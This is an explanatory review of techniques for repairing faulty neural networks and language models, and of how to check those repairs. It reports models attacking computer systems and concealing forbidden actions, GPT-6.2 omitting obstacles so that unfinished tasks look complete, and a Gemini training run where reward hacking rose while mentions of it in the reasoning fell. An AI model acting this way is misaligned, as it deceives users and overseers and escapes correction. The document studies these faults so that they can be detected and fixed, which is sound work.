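Two of the largest research teams in this field have moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where they can measure progress directly. Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December 2026. The Anthropic team had long aimed to split models into understandable components and explain how these produce behaviour, but it now gives priority to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

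One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss what led to an answer. Another is that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needs to find out why. Tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes is now one of the team's main aims.

A team can still repair a model by removing a harmful feature without understanding the rest of the model, as SHIFT did with 55 features of a classifier. But Anthropic's team now sees more promise in tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text. The company already runs monitors based on these tools on its deployed models, although Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

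## Editing weights, activations and instructions

Disabling a feature changes a trained model at only one chosen point. Developers can also refit the last layer, rewrite some weights deeper in the network, shift the model's activations, restore layers from an earlier version, or add an instruction to the input. Depending on the method, they must supply anything from a set of labelled pictures to a single sentence. Most of these repairs leave part of the fault in the model.

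### Refitting the last layer

A network that relies on a spurious correlation may have learned the features it needs but put too much weight on the spurious one in its last layer. Suppose a network sorts water birds from land birds using two features. The shape feature is +1 for a water bird and −1 for a land bird, and the background feature is +1 for water and −1 for land. If shape has a weight of 1 and background has a weight of 2, a water bird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the network classifies it as a land bird.

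Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, discard the last layer and train a new one on a small set of examples in which every combination of bird and background is equally common. The background doesn't help to predict the bird in this set, so the new layer should give it little or no weight. With a weight of 2 on the bird and 0 on the background, the water bird on land scores 2.

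This works only if the network has learned to recognise birds. To test that, the researchers trained a network on pictures in which every water bird was on water and every land bird on land. On the worst combination of bird and background, it was right only 38.4% of the time. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, it was right 94% of the time, close to the 94.7% of a network trained on balanced backgrounds. It had learned to recognise birds almost as well as that network, although it could have fitted its training data using the backgrounds alone. It was helped by earlier training, because the researchers started with a network that could already recognise many everyday objects.

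They also tried a harder case without this head start, using pictures with a simple digit in the top half and the real subject in the bottom half. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, the networks got every picture in the worst group wrong. A new last layer could still recover the subject if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a car or truck, which is much harder to learn than the digits.

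The table shows accuracy on four standard datasets, in percent, for the worst group and on average.

| Dataset | Spurious clue | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | Gender | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | Words like "never" | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
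| CivilComments (toxicity) | Groups mentioned | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

The averages fall because they weight each group by its share of the training data, where the spurious clue is useful.

This repair requires people to label the spurious clue in the small balanced set, so they need to know what the clue is. In FIND, people chose which features to disable, but here that depends on the balanced data. The background features stay in the network, so fitting another last layer to ordinary data could bring the fault back.

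Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks can discard useful features before the last layer. They fit the new classifier to features selected from all the layers, which improved accuracy on the worst-performing group in several standard tests.

### Rewriting a rule inside the network

Replacing the last layer can change how much a feature counts, but not how earlier layers compute it. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, instead changed how an inner layer treats one concept. Their classifier often failed to recognise vehicles on snowy roads. They took one picture of a police van and pasted snow over the road in a copy. They then adjusted the layer so that its input for the snowy road (the key) produces its original output for the ordinary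 road (the value), so later layers respond to snow as they would to a road.

Many changes to a layer's weights *W* would turn the key *k*\* into the value *v*\*. The method looks for one that disturbs the layer's output for other keys as little as possible. For a simple layer that just multiplies its input by *W*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, give the exact solution:

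*W*′ = *W* + Λ(*C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*\*)<sup>T</sup>, with Λ = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) / ((*C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*\*)<sup>T</sup>*k*\*).

The difference *v*\* − *Wk*\* is the correction to the output for *k*\*. The table *C* is the sum of *kk*<sup>T</sup> over the other keys, so it shows which directions they use most. The change to *W* is a rank-one update, which means it moves every output along the same line, by an amount that depends on the key.

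Suppose *k*\* is (1, 1), and the layer also handles one key (1, 0) and nine copies of (0, 1). Then *C* has 1 and 9 on its diagonal, and *C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*\* is (1, 1/9). The output for *k*\* changes by the full correction. The output for (1, 0) shifts by 90% of the correction, and the output for the more common (0, 1) shifts by only 10%. If the formula left out *C*, all ten of the other outputs would shift by 50%, and the total squared disturbance would be 2.5 instead of 0.9.

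Santurkar and colleagues edited a classifier using a single altered picture of a police van, and it then made fewer errors on real photographs of several kinds of vehicles in snow. Training the classifier further on the same picture didn't help. The edit reduced accuracy only slightly on other pictures that contain snow, with a net three more errors on the 246 in the standard test set.

They used the same method to stop CLIP from relying on a spurious clue. If someone sticks a piece of paper with the word "iPod" on a household object, CLIP may classify the object as an iPod. Editing the network to treat the word like a blank area fixed every such error in their test. Further training also fixed many of the errors, but it could teach the model to associate the word with whatever object the training picture showed.

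In a larger test with artificially altered pictures, Santurkar and colleagues edited classifiers using three examples from one class. Errors caused by the same alteration in other classes often fell by more than 20 percentage points. Further training usually caused more errors in those classes than it fixed.

The person making the edit supplies a pair of pictures and decides that the difference between them should not matter. That decision can be wrong, for instance if the classifier also has to recognise things that people can identify only by the snow. The edit changes the rule for every picture, including pictures of objects nobody considered. It doesn't change the training data, so a new model trained on the same data would probably need the same edit.

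### Edited facts in realistic use

Meng and colleagues applied the rank-one update to language models in a method called ROME. They first looked for where a model recalls a fact. They scrambled the model's representation of a subject, such as the Space Needle, and restored one internal state at a time to see which brought back the correct answer, "Seattle". Restoring states in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, had a strong effect.

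To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME averages the activity at that point over 50 random lead-ins and uses the result as the key. It then searches for a value that makes the model answer "Paris" while preserving its other information about what the Space Needle is. On a standard set of 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 22.2% of the time before the edits and 99.8% afterwards.

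Later work showed that such scores were much too optimistic. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six editing methods to correct language models' wrong answers. By the usual tests, the methods succeeded about 96% of the time. When Llama-2-7b-chat had to answer the questions normally, the average was 38.5%. ROME's score fell from 95.5% to 58.5%, and that of another method, GRACE, from 98.3% to 1.2%. Without the two worst methods, the average would still be only 52%, so they explain only part of the drop.

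One reason for the inflated scores is teacher forcing. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that the test has the model predict each token of the correct answer from the question and the correct tokens before it. Suppose the right answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the edited model would begin with a different first name. The test supplies "Horacio" anyway and gives the model credit if it continues with "Coppola". In real use, the wrong first name could make the rest of the answer wrong too.

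The usual tests also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hides anything false that follows. This is the main reason for GRACE's collapse, since models edited with it tended to give the right answer and then continue with wrong information.

Making many edits is an even bigger problem. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits to the same model one after another, the average success rate fell to about 10%. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) explains that a series of edits is harder than a single one because small unwanted changes add up and later edits can partly overwrite earlier ones. ROME also estimates *C* only once, from a sample of Wikipedia text, so its formula doesn't specifically protect the facts that earlier edits inserted.

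To edit a fact, a developer supplies the subject and the new answer. It is less clear what they would supply to correct a habit. Tülu 3's tendency to answer formal questions with code, for example, has no single subject whose key a developer could look up, and the tests described here don't cover such repairs.

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that the rank-one form of ROME's update can help identify which layer someone has edited. This could be useful to anyone checking a model with an unknown history.

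### Steering the model's activity

Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the model's internal activity while it runs. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues automated the search for directions that correspond to character traits, such as malice, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. A person supplies the trait's name and a short description, and the software does the rest:

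1. A language model writes pairs of opposite instructions, one asking for the trait and one asking the model to avoid it, along with questions that could bring it out.
2. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. The software averages the model's internal activity over the tokens of its answers, separately for each kind of instruction.
4. It subtracts one average from the other. The difference is the persona vector **v**.

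*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) used a similar procedure with five pairs of instructions. In one small Qwen model with 28 layers, it took the activity from layer 20. To steer a model, the software replaces the activity **h** at the chosen layer with

**h** + α**v**.

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it.

Developers can do this after training or during it. After training, they subtract the vector whenever the model answers. The weights still contain the trait, which comes back if someone runs the model without steering. During training, they add the vector instead. Suppose the training answers are flattering enough to require a shift of 5 units towards flattery. If steering already provides those 5 units, training should change the weights little in that direction. The developers then remove the vector, and the finished model should be about as flattering as it was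 before training. Inoculation prompting uses the same principle with an instruction in place of a vector.

In Chen and Arditi's experiments, both approaches reduced the traits, but steering after training lowered the models' scores on a test of general knowledge. Steering during training preserved the scores much better, but someone has to expect the trait before the training run.

Steering a finished model often reduces its abilities. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a comparison in which every method made models worse at following instructions as the steering became stronger. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore looks for the setting that changes the behaviour most within a fixed limit on lost ability. The usable range depends on the behaviour, the direction, the layer and the model, so a strength that works for one trait may not work for another.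 A setting that looks safe on the data used to choose it can also fail on new data.

*COAST*, a method from *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026), addresses the same problem by changing the steering itself. It keeps the overall size of the model's internal activity constant and looks for the least disruptive change that moves the activity far enough in the chosen direction. Like the rank-one update, it tries to preserve the model's other behavior.

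Developers can also write the steering into the weights, so that nobody can run the model without it. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) tested how well this lasts in five models. Later training on other data could undo much of the effect on behaviour, even though it left the edit to the weights almost intact. Checking that the edit is still there therefore doesn't prove that it still works. This matters most for open models, since their users often train them further.

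Persona vectors can also help to find risky data before training. For each training prompt *x*<sub>i</sub>, the software compares the response in the dataset, *y*<sub>i</sub>, with the response the model would have given by itself, *y*′<sub>i</sub>:

Δ*P* = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>i</sub> (**h**(*x*<sub>i</sub>, *y*<sub>i</sub>) − **h**(*x*<sub>i</sub>, *y*′<sub>i</sub>)) · **v**/‖**v**‖.

This projection measures how far the data lie from the model's usual behaviour in the direction of the trait. If the dataset's responses average 3.1 along the flattery vector and the model's own responses average 1.2, Δ*P* is 1.9, and training will probably make the model more flattering. Subtracting the model's own average corrects for prompts that would lead any model to flatter.

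Chen, Arditi and colleagues found that the projection predicted how much a trait would change in training. It also picked out individual examples that a language model had not flagged, such as confident answers to vague questions, which make a model more likely to make things up. Like the forecasts from *Alignment Forecasting*, the method covers only traits that someone has already named.

### Putting back layers from an earlier model

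If fine-tuning has damaged an ability, a developer who still has the base model can try to restore some of it by combining layers from the two models. The layers are compatible because the fine-tuned model started from the base model's weights. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) used this technique, called model stitching, to find out why fine-tuning makes some language models worse at recognising AI-written text.

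One of the models was Apertus, an open model with 32 layers. Laubrock asked it whether German textbook summaries were written by a human or an AI, and measured how strongly it favoured each answer. The results are given as *d*′, which can be converted to the share of human and AI text pairs in which the model rates the AI text as more likely to be AI-written, where guessing gives 50%.

| Lower layers | Upper layers | *d*′ | Pairs in the right order |
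|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | +0.43 | 62% |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | −0.04 | 49% |
| Base (first 8) | Fine-tuned (other 24) | +0.59 | 66% |
| Fine-tuned (first 8) | Base (other 24) | −0.50 | 36% |

Eight base layers were enough to recover the lost ability. The combined model's 66% is within the margin of error of the base model's 62%, so it was not clearly better. A second model, OLMo 2, also returned to its base level, but this took 16 base layers, and its base level was no better than guessing.

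The result shows that early layers can carry the damage, but the last row is a reason for caution. The combination in that row did worse than either complete model, yet replacing only the base model's first layer with the fine-tuned version raised *d*′ to +0.73, better than either. When a model is close to guessing, small disturbances can change how it ranks the texts. Stitched models behaved much like the originals on a judgement that fine-tuning had hardly changed, but the models were also far better at that judgement.

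Repairing a model by stitching requires no new labels, only an earlier version of the model and a test for the lost ability. It keeps the fine-tuned upper layers but discards everything the lower layers learned during fine-tuning, which could include useful changes. For example, fine-tuning had made Apertus and OLMo 2 much better at judging negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", and Laubrock traced that improvement mainly to the middle layers. Laubrock checked that the stitched models still produced fluent text, but did not test them as assistants.

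Even the restored 66% is poor, because a simple classifier based on word frequencies separated the same summaries almost perfectly. When Laubrock added about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the fine-tuning data for OLMo 2, the model improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries. But on chat messages it began to rate human texts as more AI-like than AI texts, because features that suggest AI writing in news can suggest human writing in chat.

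### Repairs written as instructions

The simplest way to correct a model is in words. *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2022) lets developers correct a text classifier with sentences of the form "if *c*, then *q*", such as "If food is described as bomb, then food is good". The difficulty is applying this patch to a review that calls the tacos "the bomb" but not to a sentence about authorities finding a real bomb in a restaurant.

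Their system handles this with two added parts. A gate estimates the probability *g* that the condition *c* holds for the text *x*, and an interpreter makes a new prediction *I* from the text and the consequence *q*. The result mixes the new prediction with the classifier's original one, *f*:

*g*(*x*, *c*) × *I*(*x*, *q*) + (1 − *g*(*x*, *c*)) × *f*(*x*).

Suppose the original classifier gives the taco review a 20% chance of being positive, the interpreter gives it 95%, and the gate is 90% sure that the patch applies. The patched prediction is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 87.5%. If the gate is only 5% sure that the patch applies to the sentence about the authorities, the prediction for that sentence barely changes.

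Murty and colleagues trained the gate and the interpreter once, on artificial examples. They replaced key words with invented ones like "zubin", whose meaning changed from one example to the next, so that the model had to use the patch to answer correctly. After that, developers could add or delete patches without further training.

The table compares the patches with two simpler repairs. The first three columns show percentage accuracy on restaurant and other reviews, and the last shows the F-score for recognising from a text whether two people are married.

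| Repair | Reviews that mention stars | Reviews with slang | Same words, ordinary meaning | Married couples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1 | 89.1 | 100.0 | 65.5 |
| Word-matching rules | 92.7 | 91.9 | 88.1 | 61.0 |
| Patch text added to the input | 90.8 | 85.2 | 70.1 | 65.7 |
| Gate and interpreter | 94.5 | 93.2 | 100.0 | 72.9 |

The patches were the only repair that helped with slang without harming the ordinary uses of the same words. Further training on 16 labelled examples gave the same improvement on slang, but it made the classifier less reliable when the words had their ordinary meaning. Developers would have needed more than 100 labelled examples to match the patches on the star reviews or the married couples.

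Patches can depend on one another. The improvement on married couples came from seven patches, and six of them lowered the F-score when used alone. The gate often applied a patch where it didn't belong, but when all seven were available, the system could usually choose one that fitted better. Deleting one patch may therefore change how the others work. The system also can't combine patches, because it applies only one to each text.

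A person writes the patch as a sentence, usually after reading 10 to 20 errors. The original classifier still contains the fault, which returns if the patch is removed. A mistaken patch is therefore easy to undo.

The 2022 model was bad at following a patch that was simply added to its input. Current language models follow instructions far better, so companies can often repair them this way without a gate. In a 2026 test described in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, asking the model for the desired content also worked better than steering features that people had selected, though the steering results came close to those of further training.

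OpenAI used an instruction to stop GPT-5.5 from mentioning goblins in Codex, and later used the same approach for a more serious fault. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models were less likely than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A user could therefore think a task was complete when it wasn't. OpenAI added instructions in Codex that substantially reduce these omissions.

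OpenAI could add the instructions to a finished model without retraining it. But they apply only in Codex, and the tendency to leave out obstacles remains in the weights. A company that builds its own product on GPT-6.2 would have to know about the problem and write similar instructions itself.

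## Checking whether a repair worked and what else it changed

Teams usually test a repaired model first on the failures that prompted the repair. Passing that test shows little, because the model may only have memorised better answers to those inputs. The repair may also have made the model worse in other ways. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, was more honest than its predecessor but sent far more money to scammers.

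### What to test

Suppose a team has repaired a chatbot that answered formally worded questions with computer code. A sound check would include:

- Fresh failures of the same kind. These are formal questions that played no part in the repair, on new subjects and with formal words other than "elucidate".
- Nearby cases where the old behaviour was right, such as formally worded requests for a program. A model that answers these in prose has learned to avoid code, not to recognise when somebody wants it.
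- A general test of abilities that have nothing to do with the fault.
- A comparison of the old and new models on each item, as well as on the totals.

The team should also run the old model on the fresh questions. If the old model rarely writes code for them either, a good result from the new model doesn't show that the repair worked.

The number of fresh questions limits what the team can conclude. If the repaired model answers 20 of them without writing code, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, since a model with that rate would pass all 20 about 5% of the time. Ruling out a rate above 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 questions without a failure.

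### Negative flips

The negative flip rate is the share of test items that the old model got right and the repaired model gets wrong:

NFR = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>i</sub> 1[old model right on *i* and new model wrong on *i*].

Suppose a team tests a customer service chatbot on the same 1,000 questions before and after a repair. The change in accuracy is the share of answers the repair corrected minus the share it made wrong, so accuracy can rise while the chatbot makes many new errors.

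| | Repaired model right | Repaired model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 860 | 40 |
| Old model wrong | 60 | 40 |

Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, but 4% of all answers change from right to wrong (the negative flip rate). If each customer relies on 20 answers that the old model got right, and each of those answers independently has a 40 in 900 chance of becoming wrong, about 60% of customers will meet at least one new error.

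Comparing individual items also shows how strong the evidence for an improvement is. Here 60 answers improved and 40 got worse. If each changed answer were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. If 21 answers had improved and one had got worse, accuracy would have risen by the same two points, but chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

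Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so some answers can flip from right to wrong without any repair. A model that has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly would show a negative flip rate of 9% when compared with itself (0.9 × 0.1). A team can run the old model twice to measure these flips, or sample many answers to each question.

Some negative flips are acceptable when a repair removes an artifact. The cleaned newsgroup classifier scored 5.4 points lower on held-out posts, so at least 5.4% of those posts were negative flips. The original classifier had probably got many of them right only because of words like "Posting". FIND's repair similarly lowered scores on newsgroup posts. The team therefore has to read the flipped items and judge whether the old model's answers were based on relevant evidence or on the artifact.

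### Sixteen methods compared

*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) is, by its own account, the first large-scale study of methods for repairing models. It cites interviews in which practitioners gave two reasons for not using published repair methods. Researchers had tested the methods inconsistently, sometimes using test data to make the repair, and practitioners feared damage to properties that the tests didn't cover.

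The study applied 16 methods to five image classifiers: one for handwritten digits (MNIST), one for faces (UTKFace) and three for everyday objects (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-10S and ImageNet). The researchers used separate data for making the repair, choosing its best version and testing the result, and repeated each experiment three times.

Six methods change the whole model, usually by retraining it on different data. For example, HUDD groups the failures by what drove the network's output and retrains on images that resemble typical cases from each group. Two methods change only selected layers. The other eight look for the neurons or weights most responsible for the failures and adjust only those.

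| What the method changes | Errors fixed | Relative change in accuracy | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 14.8% | +0.17% | 1.94% |
| Chosen layers | 6.0% | −0.50% | 0.94% |
| Chosen neurons | 7.3% | −1.01% | 1.72% |

These averages slightly favour the whole-model methods, because they leave out cases where a method couldn't run or lowered the model's accuracy by more than 10%. Whole-model methods caused all five of these large accuracy losses. In the 63 remaining combinations of method and dataset, only 11 repairs fixed more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy.

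The individual results show why one score is not enough. HUDD raised accuracy on CIFAR-10S from 65.5% to about 69%, but 6.6% of the test pictures were negative flips. Editable Training, which retrains a model so that later corrections disturb it less, fixed more than a third of the errors on the same dataset. Accuracy barely changed, because the new model misclassified 12.45% of the test pictures after the old model had classified them correctly, which is nearly a fifth of the pictures the old model got right.

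INNER, which adjusts neurons, fixed 21.9% of the original classifier's errors on 5,000 handwritten test digits. That was about 23 of roughly 105 errors, but INNER also caused about 88 new ones.

The researchers also measured robustness by how often small deliberate changes to a picture could fool the model. Editable Training improved robustness on both datasets where it worked. HUDD reduced robustness on every dataset, and the researchers suspect that it overfitted to the few failures it learned from.

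The fairness measure was the average gap between two groups in true-positive and false-positive rates. On faces, INNER narrowed the gap between racial groups by 34%, and 3M-DNN, which changes layers, widened it by 44%. The gap was small to begin with, so small changes produced these large percentages. It was 0.020 before the repairs, 0.013 after INNER and 0.029 after 3M-DNN.

No method was among the best on every measure. In general, the more a method changed the model, the more errors it fixed and the more new ones it caused. GenMuNN, a cautious method, caused almost no new errors but fixed nothing on four of the five datasets.

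The methods also did worse on larger models. Apricot, which adjusts the weights using copies of the model trained on parts of the data, fixed over 70% of the errors on handwritten digits but only 2.6% on CIFAR-10S, and it ruined the ImageNet model. The researchers attribute this to model size, but the larger models also had harder tasks, so the comparison can't separate the effects of size and difficulty.

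These results apply to ordinary misclassifications by image classifiers. They don't show how well the methods remove a spurious correlation, or how they would work on a language model.

### Reducing the damage

One remedy is to keep the old model and combine its predictions with the repaired model's, for example by averaging their probabilities, which is called soft voting. If the old model assigns the right answer a probability of 80% and the repaired model assigns it 40%, the average is 60%, so with two possible answers the combined prediction is still correct.

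Soft voting can also undo a repair. If the old model gives a wrong answer a probability of 90% and the repaired model gives it 30%, the average is again 60%, and the old error returns. Other versions use the more confident model's answer, or first adjust the two models' confidence levels to make them comparable.

You et al. tried five versions on one repaired model from each dataset and report similar trends in all of them. They give detailed results for Apricot on faces, where combining the two models reduced the harm to fairness, robustness and previously correct answers while keeping accuracy fairly high. However, this requires running both models on every input, and they acknowledge that it treats symptoms rather than causes.

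They also suggest adding a penalty for new errors to the training loss and including more examples that the model already gets right. Huang and colleagues used such examples in their ProbeLLM repairs. Another idea is to combine methods that fix different errors, since Apricot and a method called HybridRepair fixed errors on mostly different pictures.

### Some failures are easier to repair

In *The Missing Primitive*, Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied how the chance of a successful repair depends on the type of failure. For each of 182 difficult mathematics problems, they identified the key idea behind the solution, which they call the primitive. In a problem about the symmetries of a number system, for example, the primitive might be a property that every symmetry preserves.

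Researchers tested whether a model could find the idea needed to solve a problem from the problem alone, and whether it could solve the problem when given that idea. A failure is discovery-limited if the model can use the idea but can't find it, and capability-limited if it can do neither.

Three Qwen3.5 models of different sizes failed 341 times in total. The researchers then trained them on 709 problems from doctoral exams, using three methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate written proofs. In self-distillation, the model attempts a problem and learns from a copy of itself that is given the proof. ABSORB, the researchers' own method, gives the copy only the key idea and limits how strongly the copy can discourage the model's own choices. The table gives the percentage of failures that each method repaired.

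| Failure | Cases | Fine-tuning | Self-distillation | ABSORB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery-limited | 147 | 20.4 | 21.1 | 23.8 |
| Capability-limited | 147 | 6.8 | 8.2 | 10.2 |
| Finds the idea but can't use it | 27 | 11.1 | 0.0 | 18.5 |
| Can do both separately | 20 | 35.0 | 30.0 | 45.0 |

Training repaired discovery-limited failures two to three times as often as capability-limited ones. Part of this difference could be chance, because if a model can solve a problem with a hint, it probably sometimes solves it without one. Running the untrained models again would show how many failures disappear without training. The last two rows have too few cases for firm conclusions.

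New errors offset many of the repairs. Before training, the three models together answered 205 of 546 questions correctly. The reported rates imply that fine-tuning fixed 50 failures but caused 62 new ones, leaving the models worse overall, while ABSORB fixed 64 and caused 43. ABSORB's advantage over fine-tuning therefore came more from causing fewer new errors (19 fewer) than from fixing more old ones (14 more), which repair rates alone would not show.

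These failures are gaps in mathematical ability, not dataset side effects, but a similar test could help with side effects. If a chatbot answers formal questions with code but switches to prose when the user asks, it already has the right behaviour and has to learn when to use it. Kirichenko and colleagues' bird classifiers were similar, since they could recognise the birds but gave too much weight to the background. If the model fails even with a clear instruction, the team will probably need to teach it something new.

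### When a repair hides the symptom

A repair can also remove the signs of a fault without fixing it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or reward hack, is a way of earning the reward without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that only recognises the test cases.

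Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in the forum posts *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words about hacking became 61% less frequent during training, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning also rose, from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose a sample had 100 hacks at the start and the number grew by the same 26%. The model would have mentioned 89 hacks and left out 11 at the start, then mentioned 80 of 126 and left out 46 at the end. The number of unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, but counting words about hacking would show a 61% improvement, and counting the hacks mentioned in the reasoning would show one of 10%.

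In a similar run where the training signal no longer depended on the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention its hacks less. The evidence that it also caused more hacking is weaker, since reinforcement learning can teach shortcuts anyway. The run was also small and not part of any production model.

A check should therefore measure the behaviour itself, using something the repair did not train against, which in this case means examining the solutions. The same caution applies to reward correction, where a detector lowers the reward for an unwanted quality. A model can learn to avoid whatever the detector responds to, so the team needs a different detector or human readers for the final test.

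### Overfitted and unstable repairs

A team can detect overfitting by comparing the repaired model's accuracy on the failures used for the repair with its accuracy on fresh ones. If the model gets 95% of the first group right but only 30% of the second, it has mostly memorised the corrections. The team also needs data separate from the final test set for choosing between versions of a repair. If it tries many versions and keeps the one with the best test score, part of that score will be luck.

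Repeating the same repair can give very different results. On CIFAR-10, INNER fixed an average of 8.85% of the errors over three runs, with a standard deviation of 6.26 percentage points. A researcher who ran it once could have reported 3% or 15%. The two methods that change layers varied less, probably because they limit how far the weights can move.

A team can release a repaired model from a single training run if it tests that model thoroughly. Before claiming that a change to the data fixes a side effect, it has to retrain several times with different random seeds, because one good model could be a lucky result. It should also repeat the check whenever it trains a successor, since a new mixture of data can bring the fault back.

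### Simulated users and the cost of people's time

Many repair methods have been tested with feedback from simulated users, so their published results look better than they would in practice. Such tests, including those of CAIPI, show what a method could do with nearly perfect feedback, which real people rarely give. To measure the difference, researchers could have real and simulated users give feedback on the same faulty model, then compare the repaired models on fresh data.

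The time the work takes is also hard to estimate, because published times, such as those for correcting explanations with XMD, mostly cover single steps. The computing times in You et al. range from under a minute for some layer repairs to 323 hours for Editable Training on CIFAR-10S, but the paper does not report how long people spent collecting failures or judging the results.

Checking a language model can take longer than repairing it. Suppose a team reads 300 fresh cases and 300 nearby ones at 85 seconds each, the typical time readers spent on a bad reply in the study of agents described earlier. This would take one person about 14 hours, or about 28 if they also read the old model's answers. To save time, the team can use software to find the answers that changed, then read only those and a random sample of the rest.

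### How far language models can replace people

Language models already write test questions, label failures and judge answers. They are most reliable when they can compare an answer with a good reference. Xing and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the correct solution to a problem and a description of its key idea, then had it judge whether other models had found that idea. Three annotators with graduate training in mathematics judged 200 of the same cases without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with it 95.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.91. In *AlphaDiana*, where a model had to identify errors in reasoning, the kappa was 0.54.

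That result doesn't rule out the possibility that GPT-5.4 favoured its own answers. It had also drafted the descriptions of the key ideas, and it scored highest of the 12 models tested at finding them. The overall agreement covers answers from all 12 models, so a small bias towards GPT-5.4's own could go unnoticed.

People still had to check that the reference answers were right. Other researchers had already checked the collection the problems came from, but human experts rejected 18 of the 200 problems they reviewed and corrected the official answers to 15 of the remaining 182. These corrections changed the grades of 11 of GPT-5.4's responses, or 6% of the test, from wrong to right. An automatic process that trusted the original answers would have counted those 11 responses as failures, and a repair based on those supposed failures would have taught the model to give wrong answers.
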